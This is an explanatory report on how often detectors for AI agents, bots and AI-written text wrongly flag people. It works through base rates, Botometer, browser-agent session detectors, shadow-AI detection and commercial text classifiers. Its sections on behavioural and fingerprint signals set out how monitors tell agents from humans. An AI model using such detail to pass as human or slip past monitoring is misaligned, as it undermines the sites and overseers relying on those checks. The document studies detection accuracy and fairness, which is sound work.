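The correction gives a negative number when *f* is larger than *a*. A detector that is better than chance flags at least a fraction *f* of any group, so a negative result means *f* is lower among these users than in the test, or chance has distorted one of the two figures. For the same reason, the false positive rate cannot be higher than the share flagged.

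On the survey panels where Gordon and colleagues detected automation in at most 1% of respondents, all the flags could be false positives. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes a test of Prolific's check for AI agents on 125 people and 125 agent runs, in which it made no errors. With so few people, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%. CloudResearch, another panel company, reported that more than 99% of genuine respondents passed as human, which still allows a false positive rate of almost 1%. The panels could also contain more agents than were detected. The test of Prolific's check used only five different agents, and if the check misses half of the agents in the field, the true rate could be 2%.

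When AI use is common, uncertainty about the false positive rate has little effect on the estimated base rate. GPTZero flagged 29% of the admissions essays. If it catches 90% of AI essays and has no false positives, the corrected base rate is 32%. With a false positive rate of 1.4%, the highest that the researchers measured on essays from 2020, it is 31%. Sensitivity matters more. If GPTZero catches only 70% of AI essays, the base rate is about 41%.

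### Twitter's "under 5%"

A famous dispute over a base rate concerned an estimate made by human reviewers rather than software. For years Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, meaning those it could show advertisements to. In 2022 Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy the company, suggested the true share was 20% or more and tried to withdraw. Parag Agrawal, then chief executive, replied that reviewers had examined thousands of randomly chosen accounts, using private data that outsiders could not see.

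Sampling error cannot explain a gap between 5% and 20%. A random sample of 5,000 accounts would measure a share of 5% to within about 0.6 percentage points. The reviewers' mistakes could explain more of the gap, because reviewers also have a sensitivity and a false positive rate. If they recognised half of the spam accounts and never misjudged a genuine one, a measured share of 5% would mean a true share of 10%. For the true share to be 20%, they would have to miss three out of four spam accounts.

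The two sides also measured different things. Twitter counted false and spam accounts, while Musk's side used an automated classifier, Botometer, to look for bots in a different set of accounts. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as a wholly or partly automated account. That definition includes a news agency's automatic headline feed, which isn't spam, but excludes false profiles that a person runs by hand to produce spam. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before any court had ruled on the number.

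### What moves the base rate

When agents declare themselves, a site can leave them out of detection. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* describes a list of "verified" bots that the company approves by hand. Cloudflare also recognises "signed agents", which prove their origin with a cryptographic signature. On Reddit, developers who register permitted automation get an [App] label on their accounts. The label marks automation of any kind, so a moderator who writes every comment personally but uses a script for some chores could receive it.

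When some agents declare themselves, agents make up a smaller share of the remaining users. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 users are agents and 60 of them declare themselves. The base rate among the other 940 users is 4.3% instead of 10%. Our detector, which catches 90% of agents and flags 1% of people, would flag 36 of the 40 undeclared agents and 9 of the 900 people. Its flags would be correct 80% of the time, down from 91%, even though it wrongly flags the same number of people. The real drop may be larger, because agents that don't declare themselves are probably harder to catch. If the detector catches only 60% of them, 73% of its flags are correct.

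Deterrence has a similar effect. Xu and Malkin found that measures such as asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the answers. If a deterrent cuts the base rate from 10% to 2%, the share of our detector's flags that are correct falls from 91% to 65%. The deterrent seems weak on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had reached a payment decision in studies that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers running those studies paid for all of them.

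Cheap agents raise the base rate, and *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that they also make it harder to keep AI out of online research. Evidence for a rise is mixed so far. Cloudflare's count of pages that chatbots opened for users grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025. Sehgal and colleagues found no upward trend in AI help on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026, but their data end before the newest agents appeared.

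Some apparent rises in bot traffic come from changes in how traffic is labelled. On 24 September 2026, the bot share in Cloudflare's data jumped by about two percentage points worldwide, and it also jumped that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably changed what it classifies as automated, since people and bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to change their behaviour on the same day.

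### Where AI is no longer rare

The table shows what the measured rates would mean for the same detector:

| Setting | What counts as AI | Base rate | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, all submissions (Sehgal and colleagues) | ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1% | 48% |
| Panels other than MTurk (Gordon and colleagues) | automated respondent | at most 1% | at most 48% |
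| MTurk (Gordon and colleagues) | automated respondent | 11–16% | 92–94% |
| Admissions essays, 2025 | mostly AI-generated essay | 29% | 97% |
| Crowd work with much writing (Lin) | worker reports using a language model | about 33% | 98% |
| MTurk, the worst rate that Xu and Malkin found | AI-assisted answer | over 80% | over 99% |

On MTurk, in text-heavy crowd work and in some admissions pools, AI is no longer so rare that false positives make up a large part of the flags. On Prolific and most other panels, false positives still could. A flag from the same detector is therefore far more trustworthy on MTurk than on Prolific, unless other evidence already suggests that the Prolific worker uses AI. Five per cent of workers on Prolific produced most of the AI-assisted submissions there, so the base rate for someone with a record of AI use is much higher than 1%.

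## How often do behaviour and account detectors flag people?

Published tests of behaviour and account detectors give false positive rates from zero to about 7%. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that caught every agent would have no false flags if its false positive rate were zero, but only about 12% of its flags would be correct if the rate were 7%. Much of the variation in these rates depends on whom the researchers tested, and hardly any of them tested the people whose ordinary habits look most automated.

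### What the detectors read

Account detectors use an account's history. Twitter detectors use hundreds or thousands of measurements, according to *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023). These cover the account's profile (such as its number of followers), the timing of its posts, the network of accounts it follows and the wording of its posts. Early detectors used little more than the profile. The literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes how their accuracy fell as bots got better at imitating people, which led researchers to add more kinds of data.

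The review also concludes that nobody can tell the newest bots from people by examining accounts one at a time, so detectors increasingly look for groups of accounts that do the same things at about the same time. This probably changes who gets wrongly flagged, because supporters of a campaign who all repost the same message within an hour also fit that pattern.

Session detectors use data from only one visit. A script on the page records each pointer movement, button press and release, keystroke and scroll, with its time in milliseconds. The detector uses these events to calculate measurements such as mouse movements per second, the spread of click lengths and the gap between keystrokes. Many detectors also use the browser's fingerprint, its combination of screen size, fonts, time zone and other settings. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) derived 50 measurements from behaviour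 and 418 from the fingerprint.

### Botometer

The best-studied account detector is Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts from 0 (like a human) to 1 (like a bot). Social scientists used it more than any other tool to count bots. They usually picked a cut-off and treated every account above it as a bot, although Botometer's developers advised against this.

For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts came from five datasets: 516 German members of parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 mostly English-language bots, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had sorted by hand into humans and bots. Most of these accounts should have been easy to classify, since the politicians were real people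 with official accounts and most of the bots were labelled as bots in their profiles.

Over all the accounts, the area under the ROC curve was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 that Botometer's makers had reported. It was 0.93 for telling US politicians from bots and only 0.76 for telling German politicians from German bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then reweighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate from Botometer's makers, and applied two cut-offs from published studies. One study had used the main score and the other a second score that Botometer provides, the "complete automation probability". The last column follows from the other figures:

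| Accounts | Cut-off | Bots caught | Share of flags that were correct | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | main score, 0.76 | 20% | 59% | about 2.5% |
| All five datasets | second score, 0.25 | 29% | 55% | about 4% |
| German politicians and bots | main score, 0.76 | 10% | 24% | about 5.5% |
| German politicians and bots | second score, 0.25 | 18% | 30% | about 7% |

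If bots made up 5% of accounts, the highest share Twitter acknowledged, 30% of the flags in the first row would be correct. At a base rate of 1%, about 8% would be correct.

Botometer catches more bots at a cut-off of 0.43, which the Pew Research Center used, than at 0.76, but it also flags more people. Raising the cut-off far enough makes nearly every flag correct on the combined data, but Botometer then misses nearly every bot. With the German politicians, most flags were wrong at almost any cut-off.

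The scores also drifted. Over the three months, 27% of the mostly English-language bots were above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, as were 7.4% of the German politicians, 3.1% of the hand-sorted humans and 0.6% of the US politicians. A researcher who repeated a one-day count a week later would have counted a partly different set of people as bots. A platform that acted the first time an account crossed the threshold would wrongly act against more people than the false positive rate for any one day suggests.

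Botometer's makers objected that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one who had, a woman whose Facebook posts were automatically shared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. Botometer's makers later released a version that performed better overall, so these error rates apply to the 2019 version.

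In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They defined a social bot as an automated account that a malicious actor runs to manipulate public opinion, so their result does not rule out harmless automated accounts. But the studies they examined had claimed to find the malicious kind.

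Botometer is now mostly of historical interest. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* offers archived Twitter scores and computes new ones only from data that its users supply.

### Near-perfect accuracy from one question

Botometer had a published record of errors, but many other account detectors have near-perfect reported accuracy on standard datasets. Hays and colleagues set out to explain why. They had needed to remove bots from their data for a different project, and an off-the-shelf model was right on 99% of accounts at the first attempt. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," team member Zachary Schutzman told Walsh in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*.

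The researchers then compared the best published models with decision trees limited to four yes/no questions in a row. On seven of the ten datasets where they could compare the two, the trees came within five percentage points of the best model's accuracy. On one widely used set of 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots, checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98% of accounts correctly.

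Asking whether an account has mentioned an earthquake works in this dataset because its genuine users came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes. On Twitter as a whole, the same rule would flag everyone who has never mentioned one. In another dataset, where verified accounts were automatically labelled as human, checking whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, within five points of the best model.

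A complex model can learn the same quirks of data collection without anyone noticing. To find out how much else the models had learned, Hays and colleagues tested a model on each of the ten datasets after training it on the other nine. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the sensitivity and the share of humans passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the ten datasets. A score of 0.55 means that the sensitivity is only ten percentage points higher than the false positive rate. For example, the detector might catch 50% of bots while flagging 40% of people.

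The model did better on the other four datasets, scoring up to 0.84, but most of those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The test used only four simple counts, such as followers and tweets, and a richer model might transfer somewhat better. Hays and colleagues think this is implausible, because a few questions already capture most of what a model can learn from each dataset.

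The labels can also be wrong. In most of the datasets, people decided by eye which accounts were bots, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to see accounts whose opinions they oppose as bots. If a labeller and a detector both mistake a person for a bot, the test counts the flag as correct. The measured false positive rate is then too low, and more data labelled the same way will not correct it.

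### Agents driving a browser

An accident of collection can enter any dataset in which the humans and the machines come from different places. The most detailed test of session detectors on AI agents has this design. In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, combined three sources:

- The agents were real. Claude's 1,025 browser sessions covered ten tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia.
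- The humans were real too, but they came from a public dataset of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse.
- The bots were simulated. The researchers drew each measurement for 5,000 sessions from bell curves based on earlier literature. About a third of these bots produced no mouse or keyboard activity, a third moved crudely, and the rest overlapped with humans on purpose.

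When the only labels were "human" and "bot", three of the four detectors labelled many agents human. The two that missed the most agents gave them an average 63% probability of being bots, which is close to even odds. The fourth caught every agent, but the researchers consider this a coincidence because the agents' sessions lacked scroll events, like many of the simulated bots' sessions.

Adding agent sessions to the training data under a third label closed this gap, and the researchers conclude that two labels cannot represent three kinds of visitor. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a two-label detector would catch agents if somebody trained it on agents labelled as bots. Training on examples of agents was therefore probably what closed the gap. The third label is still useful because it lets a site treat a shopper's agent differently from a spam bot.

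For the three-label test, the researchers took 1,025 sessions of each kind and used 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They did this with three types of model and ten random draws for each. In all 30 runs, the detector identified every agent and didn't label anyone else as an agent.

That is a false positive rate of zero for the label "agent", but the same detectors labelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of the humans as bots. For a site that blocks both agents and bots, this second rate is the one that matters, because either label locks a person out. If 0.1% of the site's users were agents and it had no other bots, only 6% to 13% of its flags would be correct. The 0.7% to 1.5% rate is itself uncertain, because it depends on how closely the simulated bots resemble real ones.

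### How much does a perfect score prove?

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a fraction *f* of people. The chance that it flags none of *n* people is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*fn*) when *f* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3. So if a test on *n* people produces no false positives, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

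Each run of the Munich test contained about 154 human sessions, so a clean result allows a rate of up to 1.9%. Even if the researchers had tested all 1,025 human sessions in the balanced set without an error, the rate could be 0.3%. The table shows what these limits mean for a detector that catches every agent:

| Human sessions tested without an error | Highest plausible *f* | Share of flags correct, 1% agents | Share of flags correct, 0.1% agents |
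|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 1.9% | at least 34% | at least 5% |
| 1,025 | 0.3% | at least 78% | at least 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | at least 91% | at least 50% |
| 13,000 | 0.02% | at least 98% | at least 81% |

Pooling the ten draws would give about 1,540 test sessions and a limit near 0.2%, but some of those sessions are repeats. Each balanced set leaves out roughly 13,000 other sessions in the public dataset. Running a finished detector on them would tighten the limit with little extra effort.

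The balanced classes also raise the detectors' reported precision, the share of flags that are correct. Choudhary and colleagues recommend small detectors that use only two measurements. In a test where a third of the sessions were agents, one of these detectors caught every agent, and 99.4% of its flags were correct. Its false positive rate was therefore about 0.3%, assuming it mislabels humans and bots as agents equally often. At that rate, if 0.1% of users were agents, about 25% of its flags would be correct.

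All of these limits assume that the people in the test resemble the people on the site. The humans in the Munich data were solving CAPTCHAs and never typed or scrolled, while the agents did both. A detector could have scored perfectly by learning that anyone who types is an agent. To prevent this, the researchers removed every measurement related to typing, scrolling or the task. The detectors still misclassified no agents, but the share of humans they labelled as bots rose to between 2.3% and 3.4%.

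This check rules out the simplest explanation. But everyone in the human data was using a mouse to solve a puzzle, so the check can't show whether the detector would flag people who barely use one. These people may also lack the pointer movements whose absence distinguished the agents.

### When people and agents do the same tasks

To compare agents and people on the same tasks, Wang and colleagues built a website where seven commercial and open-source agents and 56 students all booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum thread. Classifiers that used only behaviour correctly identified almost every session as a person's or a particular agent's. Adding the browser's fingerprint removed the remaining errors.

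The students contributed 546 sessions, of which about 109 would have been in the test set. Even with no errors in 109 sessions, the false positive rate could be almost 3%. Each student also did every task several times, so the classifier was probably trained on other sessions from the students in the test set.

When the researchers tested the behaviour-only detector on a task they had left out of its training, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. F1 combines sensitivity and precision, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The score falls both when the detector flags a student and when it mistakes one agent for another, so it is not a false positive rate. The drop does show that behaviour on one kind of page is a poor guide to behaviour on another. A site that trains a detector on its checkout page should test it again before using it on its forum.

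Adding fingerprints kept the score above 0.93 on new tasks. But the students used their own computers, while the researchers ran the local agents on three lab machines, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the lab's machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may share fingerprints in practice, which will happen whenever an agent runs in its owner's browser.

Accuracy also depends on how much of a visit the detector has seen. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports 100% accuracy in telling six agents from people and older crawlers, but an F1 score of just over 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests. In Wang and colleagues' test, behavioural evidence took about three minutes to reach its full strength. A site that wants to stop an agent before it loads a second page has to decide on much weaker evidence than these headline results rely on.

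Fingerprinting did worse in a test on more human requests. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) flags combinations of settings that no real device should have, such as a browser that identifies itself as a phone browser but reports desktop hardware. Its rules wrongly flagged about 70 of 2,206 requests from real students, or 3.16%. At a base rate of 1%, at most 24% of such flags would be correct. The paper therefore recommends that sites respond to a flag with a CAPTCHA instead of a block.

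### Behavioural twins

Better data would reduce many of these errors. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, November 2026), a study of company computers, describes a kind that better data cannot remove. Canale and Soulis wanted to find AI agents that employees run without approval. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the machine, as many ordinary scripts do.

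Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically and differ only in identity, meaning which software they are and which service they contact. For example, one might request instructions from a language model while the other checks an index of software packages for updates. A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input from both, so it must flag both or pass both. If it flags an agent that has a harmless twin, it will also flag the twin, which is a false positive.

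Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which they had built as twins of agents. They compared two simple behavioural rules with their own tool, Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider:

| Detector | Agents caught | Twins flagged | Other harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
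| Connection and commands, from a scripting program | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Connection and commands, from any program | 10 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12, two of them in only three of five runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The other workload that both behavioural rules flagged was "npm install", a command that many programmers run every day to download packages. The overall rate of four in nine can't be applied to a real office, because the researchers chose the workloads to be difficult. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine, but this is also weak evidence, because with so few workloads its true false positive rate could be as high as 28%. An earlier version flagged one of the nine, and the researchers then changed the rule that caused it.

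The argument applies only to agents that behave exactly like ordinary scripts. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents may pause and act in ways that scripts do not. A detector that measured timing closely might tell the two apart, but Canale and Soulis did not test one.

The problem is harder for a website than for software on a company laptop. The software can look up which service a program is connecting to, but a website cannot see whether a visitor's computer is in contact with an AI provider. The Munich detectors react to browser automation with or without AI, so a script that fills in a weekly timesheet may behave just like an agent that does the same job.

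### People whose ordinary use looks automated

Some people produce the same signals as a machine without running any automation. Keyboard users are the clearest case, because moving to a link with the Tab key and pressing Enter produces a click with no pointer movement before it. Many blind people navigate this way with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. In Wang and colleagues' data, the same lack of movement was one of the strongest signs of an agent, because agents' pointers jumped straight to the target of each click. A tap on a phone looks similar, although a site can usually tell that a device has a touch screen.

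None of the studies above measured how often their detectors flag keyboard or screen-reader users. The overall false positive rate can completely hide errors in such a group. Suppose that 1% of people navigate by keyboard, and that a detector flags half of them but no other humans. A test on mouse users alone would find no errors, however large it was. On a platform with a million accounts, 0.1% of them agents, the detector would flag about 5,000 people. If it also caught 90% of the agents, 15% of its flags would be correct. It would probably flag the same 5,000 people at every visit.

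A site could try to recognise these users and exempt them, but this would require it to record who is disabled. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how screen-reader users log in, confirmed that websites can detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension, along with other assistive extensions. The paper presents this as a threat because an attacker could use it to target blind people.

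Privacy tools cause a different kind of error. Some change the settings a browser reports so that advertisers cannot track its owner across sites. This can produce a combination of settings that no real device has, and the rules in *FP-Inconsistent* flag such combinations. The wrongly flagged student requests most likely came from people whose browsers misreported their own name and version. The paper's separate experiments with privacy tools also produced false positives.

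Fast typists are at less risk from AI-agent detectors than one might expect. Someone who types 120 words a minute presses a key about every 100 milliseconds. The agents that pressed keys in Wang and colleagues' study averaged gaps of under 10 milliseconds, and their gaps varied far less than people's. Detectors for older bots may be more likely to flag fast typists. Choudhary and colleagues assumed an average gap of 180 milliseconds for people and 120 for their most human-like simulated bots. Under their assumptions, a gap of 100 milliseconds is about three times as likely to come from such a bot as from a person.

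People who don't type at all may be more likely to be flagged. Three of the seven agents pasted their text into forms, and Claude by default filled in each field in a single step. Many people also paste in replies they wrote elsewhere, and password managers and browser autofill enter text without keystrokes. A detector that treats missing keystrokes as a sign of AI will therefore wrongly flag some people at login and checkout, where they use these tools most.

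## How often do AI-text detectors flag human writing?

In independent tests at ordinary settings, the leading commercial text classifiers wrongly flagged between zero and seven in every 1,000 human texts, while some free detectors flagged nearly all of them. If 1% of essays were AI-written and a classifier wrongly flagged seven in every 1,000 human essays, about four in ten of its flags would be wrong, even if it caught every AI-written essay.

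### How the detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, so the detector runs the text through such a model and records the probability of each word the writer actually used. It then combines these probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for a text of *n* words, into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

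If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, equivalent to 20 equally likely choices for each word. Chatbots favour likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, and the detector flags any text with perplexity below a cut-off.

People also write predictable text, especially when they have a limited vocabulary or must follow a fixed format. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the extreme example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. Some newer methods, such as Binoculars, compare the probabilities from two language models, which partly corrects for subjects that make any text predictable.

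Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. OpenAI made the examples for its classifier by splitting human texts into prompts and responses, then having language models respond to the same prompts. Both texts in a pair cover the same topic, so the classifier cannot succeed by recognising topics alone, as the rule that looked for "earthquake" did on Twitter accounts. But it can learn any other difference between the human and AI samples, including some that may have nothing to do with AI. OpenAI warned that such a classifier is sometimes extremely confident in a wrong prediction when the text is very different from its training data.

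Pangram reduces false positives by running its model on large collections of human text, adding any texts it wrongly flags to the training data, and retraining. After several rounds, the model makes very few errors on similar writing. It may still make more on kinds of writing missing from the collections, so the company's description of version 3.1 separates tests on sources used in training from tests on new sources.

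### The early record

OpenAI released its AI-text classifier in January 2023. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and 9% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. At those rates, in a class where 10% of essays were AI-written, only 24% of its flags would have been correct. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

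The best-known finding about false positives comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

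Liang and colleagues suspected that a narrower vocabulary made the TOEFL essays more predictable. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The first result is stronger evidence, because the detectors flagged the essays less even though an AI had edited them. Some of the extra flags in the second may have come from ChatGPT's editing rather than the simpler words.

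The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language, because the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and the American ones from a dataset of school essays. The researchers also warned that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a blog post by Do for British universities, still opens with the 61% figure. That figure describes seven detectors from early 2023 and cannot be used as the error rate of a current one.

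### Do newer detectors still flag second-language writers more often?

Isley and colleagues made a better comparison by studying admissions essays from people who were all applying to the same master's program and answering the same questions. They found no evidence that the false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

This rules out a gap as large as the one in 2023, but the study could have missed a smaller one. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged only 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. Judging by the study's standard errors, that is about 30 people. Even if GPTZero flagged international applicants twice as often as domestic ones, the difference might not be detectable with so few cases.

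*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), however, cites a test by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detectors more often labelled essays by English learners as AI. It also notes that people in any group can write formally or follow a rigid template. Part of a gap between groups may therefore come from what people were writing and under what conditions.

One way to separate language from writer and topic is to compare two versions of the same text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used manuscripts by non-native speakers that native-speaking editors had corrected. They ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions. The results for five of them, on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, show how much depends on the detector:

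| Detector | What it uses | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | how highly a model ranks each word | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | word probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | two models' probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | training examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa | training examples from GPT-2 | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Editing lowered the flag rate for MAGE but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT, which suggests that non-native English was not what triggered Fast-DetectGPT's flags. The rate probably rose because language models assign low probability to grammatical mistakes, so correcting them makes a text more predictable. Liang and colleagues' rewriting had the opposite effect because it introduced less common words.

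The test included no AI-written texts, so it does not show whether Binoculars detects enough AI writing to be useful. It also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it measures the effect of editing rather than the gap between native and non-native writers. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

Researchers have begun to look at other groups. *BAID* (2025), a collection of tests for bias in detectors, covers race, disability, age and dialect as well as learners of English. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism forum posts were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the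 researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% and 1.2%.

That gap is small, and nobody could confirm which writers were autistic. The study also provides little evidence about the commercial tools that schools now buy, because its detector dates from 2019.

### Three commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts

The broadest independent test of commercial tools is Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Then they had four AI models write a counterpart to each one. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output.

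Each detector gives a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of human texts flagged at three thresholds, and the share of AI texts missed at the middle one, which varied with the AI model:

| Detector | Human texts flagged at 0.1 | at 0.5 | at 0.9 | AI texts missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
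| RoBERTa | 97.7% | 95.0% | 89.9% | 0.5–1.8% |

GPTZero's false positive rate is 0.71% at every threshold, which implies that it scored hardly any human texts between 0.1 and 0.9. A school that raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would still have flagged the same human texts. The rate amounts to 14 texts, so the true rate on such a mixture could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%.

The RoBERTa figures may be unreliable. Chambers and Kelley used what appears to be the same detector, and it flagged under 2% of Reddit posts. Differences in genre are unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 95%. One team may have mistaken the probability that a text is human for the probability that it is AI.

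Jabarian and Imas also reported error rates by genre. For this they gave each detector whichever threshold made its sensitivity minus its false positive rate as large as possible:

| Genre | Average length in words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.75% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
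| News articles | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0% |

(The rates appear to be averages over the four AI models, which is how 100 restaurant reviews can give 0.75%.)

False positive rates were highest for short reviews, especially passages under 50 words. On Amazon and restaurant reviews of that length, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% and Pangram about 2%. Originality.ai did not score some of these passages because they were too short.

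The choice of threshold explains some of Pangram's errors. Its threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.002, far below the 0.5 at which it flagged none of the 1,992 texts. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised sensitivity minus the false positive rate. This weights the two equally, as a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts does, so the threshold is too low where AI writing is rare. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors, so a detector would probably do somewhat worse on new texts.

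### Essays from before ChatGPT

Essays written before ChatGPT are the best available sample of human writing because few ordinary people used earlier language models. Students today may have used AI and may not admit it.

Admissions essays have other advantages over the news articles and novels used in most tests. Applicants wrote them for a real purpose, under the same pressure as later applicants whom a detector might flag. The essays are also private, so they are less likely than published text to be in a detector's training data.

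Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from the three admissions cycles before AI use became common. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is "AI", "human" or "mixed", chooses the likeliest label and reports low, medium or high confidence. The share of essays it flagged depended heavily on which of these results counted as a flag:

| What counts as a flag | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2021 | Essays, 2022 | Applicants with at least one flag |
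|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

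Counting "mixed" labels and accepting any confidence level raised GPTZero's false positive rate at least fivefold in every year, and about fourteenfold in 2020. If 1% of essays were AI-written and the strictest setting caught 90% of them, about 90% of its flags would be correct. At the loosest setting, at most 42% of flags would be correct, even if GPTZero caught every AI essay.

Two accurate reports on the same detector can give false positive rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether they count a "mixed" verdict on human writing as an error. Epoch AI, a research institute that has tested the same three commercial detectors as Jabarian and Imas, counts only an "AI" verdict. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of cheating will have a much higher error rate than such tests show.

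The 2022 figures may overstate the false positive rate. At every setting, both detectors flagged at least as many essays in 2022 as in either earlier year. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, and the researchers assume that almost no applicants had time to use it. If a few did, some of the flags on their essays were correct, so the 2020 and 2021 figures are safer estimates.

Extra text and formatting in a document can also change a detector's verdict. The researchers converted the applications from PDF files and then removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting. Across all six years, this cleaning changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A school that uploads whole documents, including the assignment's wording, could get more false positives than these tables suggest.

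### Vendors' claims and the number of texts needed to test them

The companies that sell detectors state their own error rates. The table sets them beside independent results:

| Detector | Vendor's claim | Vendor's evidence | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | under 1% of documents | 800,000 texts from before GPT | not included in the tests above |
| GPTZero | 1% | stated on its website | 0.7% (Jabarian and Imas); 0.1–0.3% at the strictest setting (Isley and colleagues) |
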